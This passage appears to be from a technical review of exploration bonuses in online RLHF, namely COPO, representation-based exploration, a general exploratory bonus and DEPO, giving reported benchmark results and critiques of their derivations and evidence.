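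Bai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on 60,000 prompts, with a reward model of 0.4 billion parameters ranking the answers. They compared COPO with DPO on newly generated answers and with SELM, another exploration method. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions on which a language model judges the answers, after the third round:

| Method | Zephyr 7B, adjusted for length | Llama 3 8B, adjusted for length | Llama 3 8B, unadjusted |
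|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 33.2% | 32.2% |
| SELM | 24.3% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| COPO | 26.9% | 35.5% | 32.9% |

COPO's advantage is clearest for Zephyr, but Zephyr's answers grew longer in the last round and its adjusted win rate fell from 27.2%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages long answers because these differ from earlier ones. A reward model that already scores long answers too highly would make this problem worse.

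### Novelty in a language model's own features

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the same quadratic form, eᵀM⁻¹e, without a learned reward. They average a language model's last-layer states over all the tokens of an answer and project the result to 512 dimensions. Averaging was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the last or second-to-last token.

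In one setting, the model generates many answers to a prompt, and the method repeatedly selects the one with the largest eᵀM⁻¹e, updating M⁻¹ after each selection with the Sherman–Morrison formula. A program then checks the selected answers. In the other setting, the method adds a multiple of eᵀM⁻¹e to the correctness reward in GRPO, with M computed from the current group of answers to the prompt. For example, if seven of eight answers have the same embedding of length 1 and the eighth has a perpendicular embedding of length 1, then with λ = 1, eᵀM⁻¹e is 0.125 for each of the seven and 0.5 for the eighth.

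This bonus measures only how much an answer differs from others to the same prompt, not whether people would prefer it, so a wrong answer can earn it by being unusual. That does little harm when a program reliably checks correctness, but with a learned reward, it could lead the policy to answers that the reward model cannot score accurately.

Selecting diverse answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made checking more than 50% more efficient on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The model still had to generate all the candidates, so this reduced checking but not computation. When diverse selection was used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 80 attempts at problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to match the success rate that ordinary GRPO reached with 256.

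### A bonus that changes nothing

Several exploration methods do not compute uncertainty. They train the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to maximise the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective J(π,r). This second goal acts as an exploration bonus and is meant to make the reward model optimistic wherever the data permit. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the bonus does not change the resulting policies.

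The reason is the same blind spot in the Bradley–Terry loss that leaves the level of a reward undetermined. If π_r is the best policy for reward r, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+C(x), \qquad \max_\pi J(\pi,r)=\mathbb E_x[\,C(x)\,].$$

The bonus depends only on C(x), while the comparisons and the best policy depend only on the other term. The reward model can therefore get the full bonus by raising every answer's reward equally, which does not make the policy explore. For some other measures of distance between policies, the bonus even moves the policy back towards π₀.

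Li, Oh and Li call a bonus optimistic if it favours an answer more strongly the less often earlier policies produced it, and they use π₀ to represent those policies. Their remedy makes the reward inside the bonus depend on π₀ in a way that offsets the pull of the KL penalty. One version adds a multiple of

$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}[\,\pi(y|x)\,],$$

which discourages each answer in proportion to its probability under π₀. An answer with probability 0.5 gets 50 times the downward push of one with probability 0.01, so probability moves towards rare answers. In practice, they apply the bonus only to rejected answers, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. It uses no embeddings and measures rarity, not doubt about the reward.

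The objection applies to the bonus as defined in theory. In practice, SELM and two similar methods, XPO and VPO, use approximations that satisfy the new condition, and Li, Oh and Li show that these are special cases of their formula. For a Mistral model, the win rate over the starting model was 78.4% with DPO, 79.7% with XPO, and between 79.7% and 81.0% with the three new bonuses under the KL penalty. For a Llama model, it was 73.1% with DPO, 74.2% with SELM, and between 74.3% and 75.0% with the new bonuses under the same penalty. The gain was larger after training on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 56.9% with DPO to about 62% with the new bonuses.

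### Data-dependent exploration

Li, Oh and Li avoid bonuses like the last-layer width partly because they consider them too computationally demanding for language models. The computation is modest if the matrix covers only a few hundred features. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use 512, taken from the averaged last-layer states of the frozen starting model. Their method, DEPO, computes the width of each pair's difference using the unweighted difference covariance H of all past comparisons. Of the exploration bonuses described here, DEPO's comes closest to measuring uncertainty about the reward, provided that the reward is linear in those features.

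Their regret bound contains a term of order d√T in the worst case. If the squared component of a new difference along every direction is at least γ in expectation, the term becomes √(dT/γ), which they present as an improvement. But they also limit differences to length 1, so the expected squared components along d orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, and γ cannot exceed 1/d. This makes √(dT/γ) at least d√T, so the new bound improves on the old one by logarithmic factors at most.

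In practice, DEPO sets the radius to 0.02 divided by the median width of past comparisons. A typical bonus is therefore about 0.02 points however much data the method has collected, and only the relative widths matter. For a sampled answer y′ in a past pair, the training objective includes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_0(y'|x)}+\text{width}\right).$$

The width does not depend on the policy, so it affects training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid. It strengthens the push towards an uncertain answer if the policy makes that answer sufficiently less likely than π₀ did, and weakens the push otherwise. This could recover answers that training made unlikely too early, which is the stated purpose, but a width of 0.02 changes the push by at most 2%.

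The table compares DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO (Chen and colleagues' method) after three rounds. A reward model supplied the preferences for the first two columns. For the programming problems, the preferred program was the one that passed more tests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Easy programs | Medium programs | Hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
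| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO had the highest score in every column, but it is unclear whether the width was responsible. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried scales of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 for the bonus, but not zero, which would have removed only the bonus from the objective.

They also report that DEPO's comparisons covered more of the feature space, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, compared with 73% for DPO. These figures conflict with others in the same table. The ten largest eigenvalues of DEPO's matrix account for 59% of the total, so by the paper's formula, the effective dimension can be at most 29 out of 512, or about 6%.
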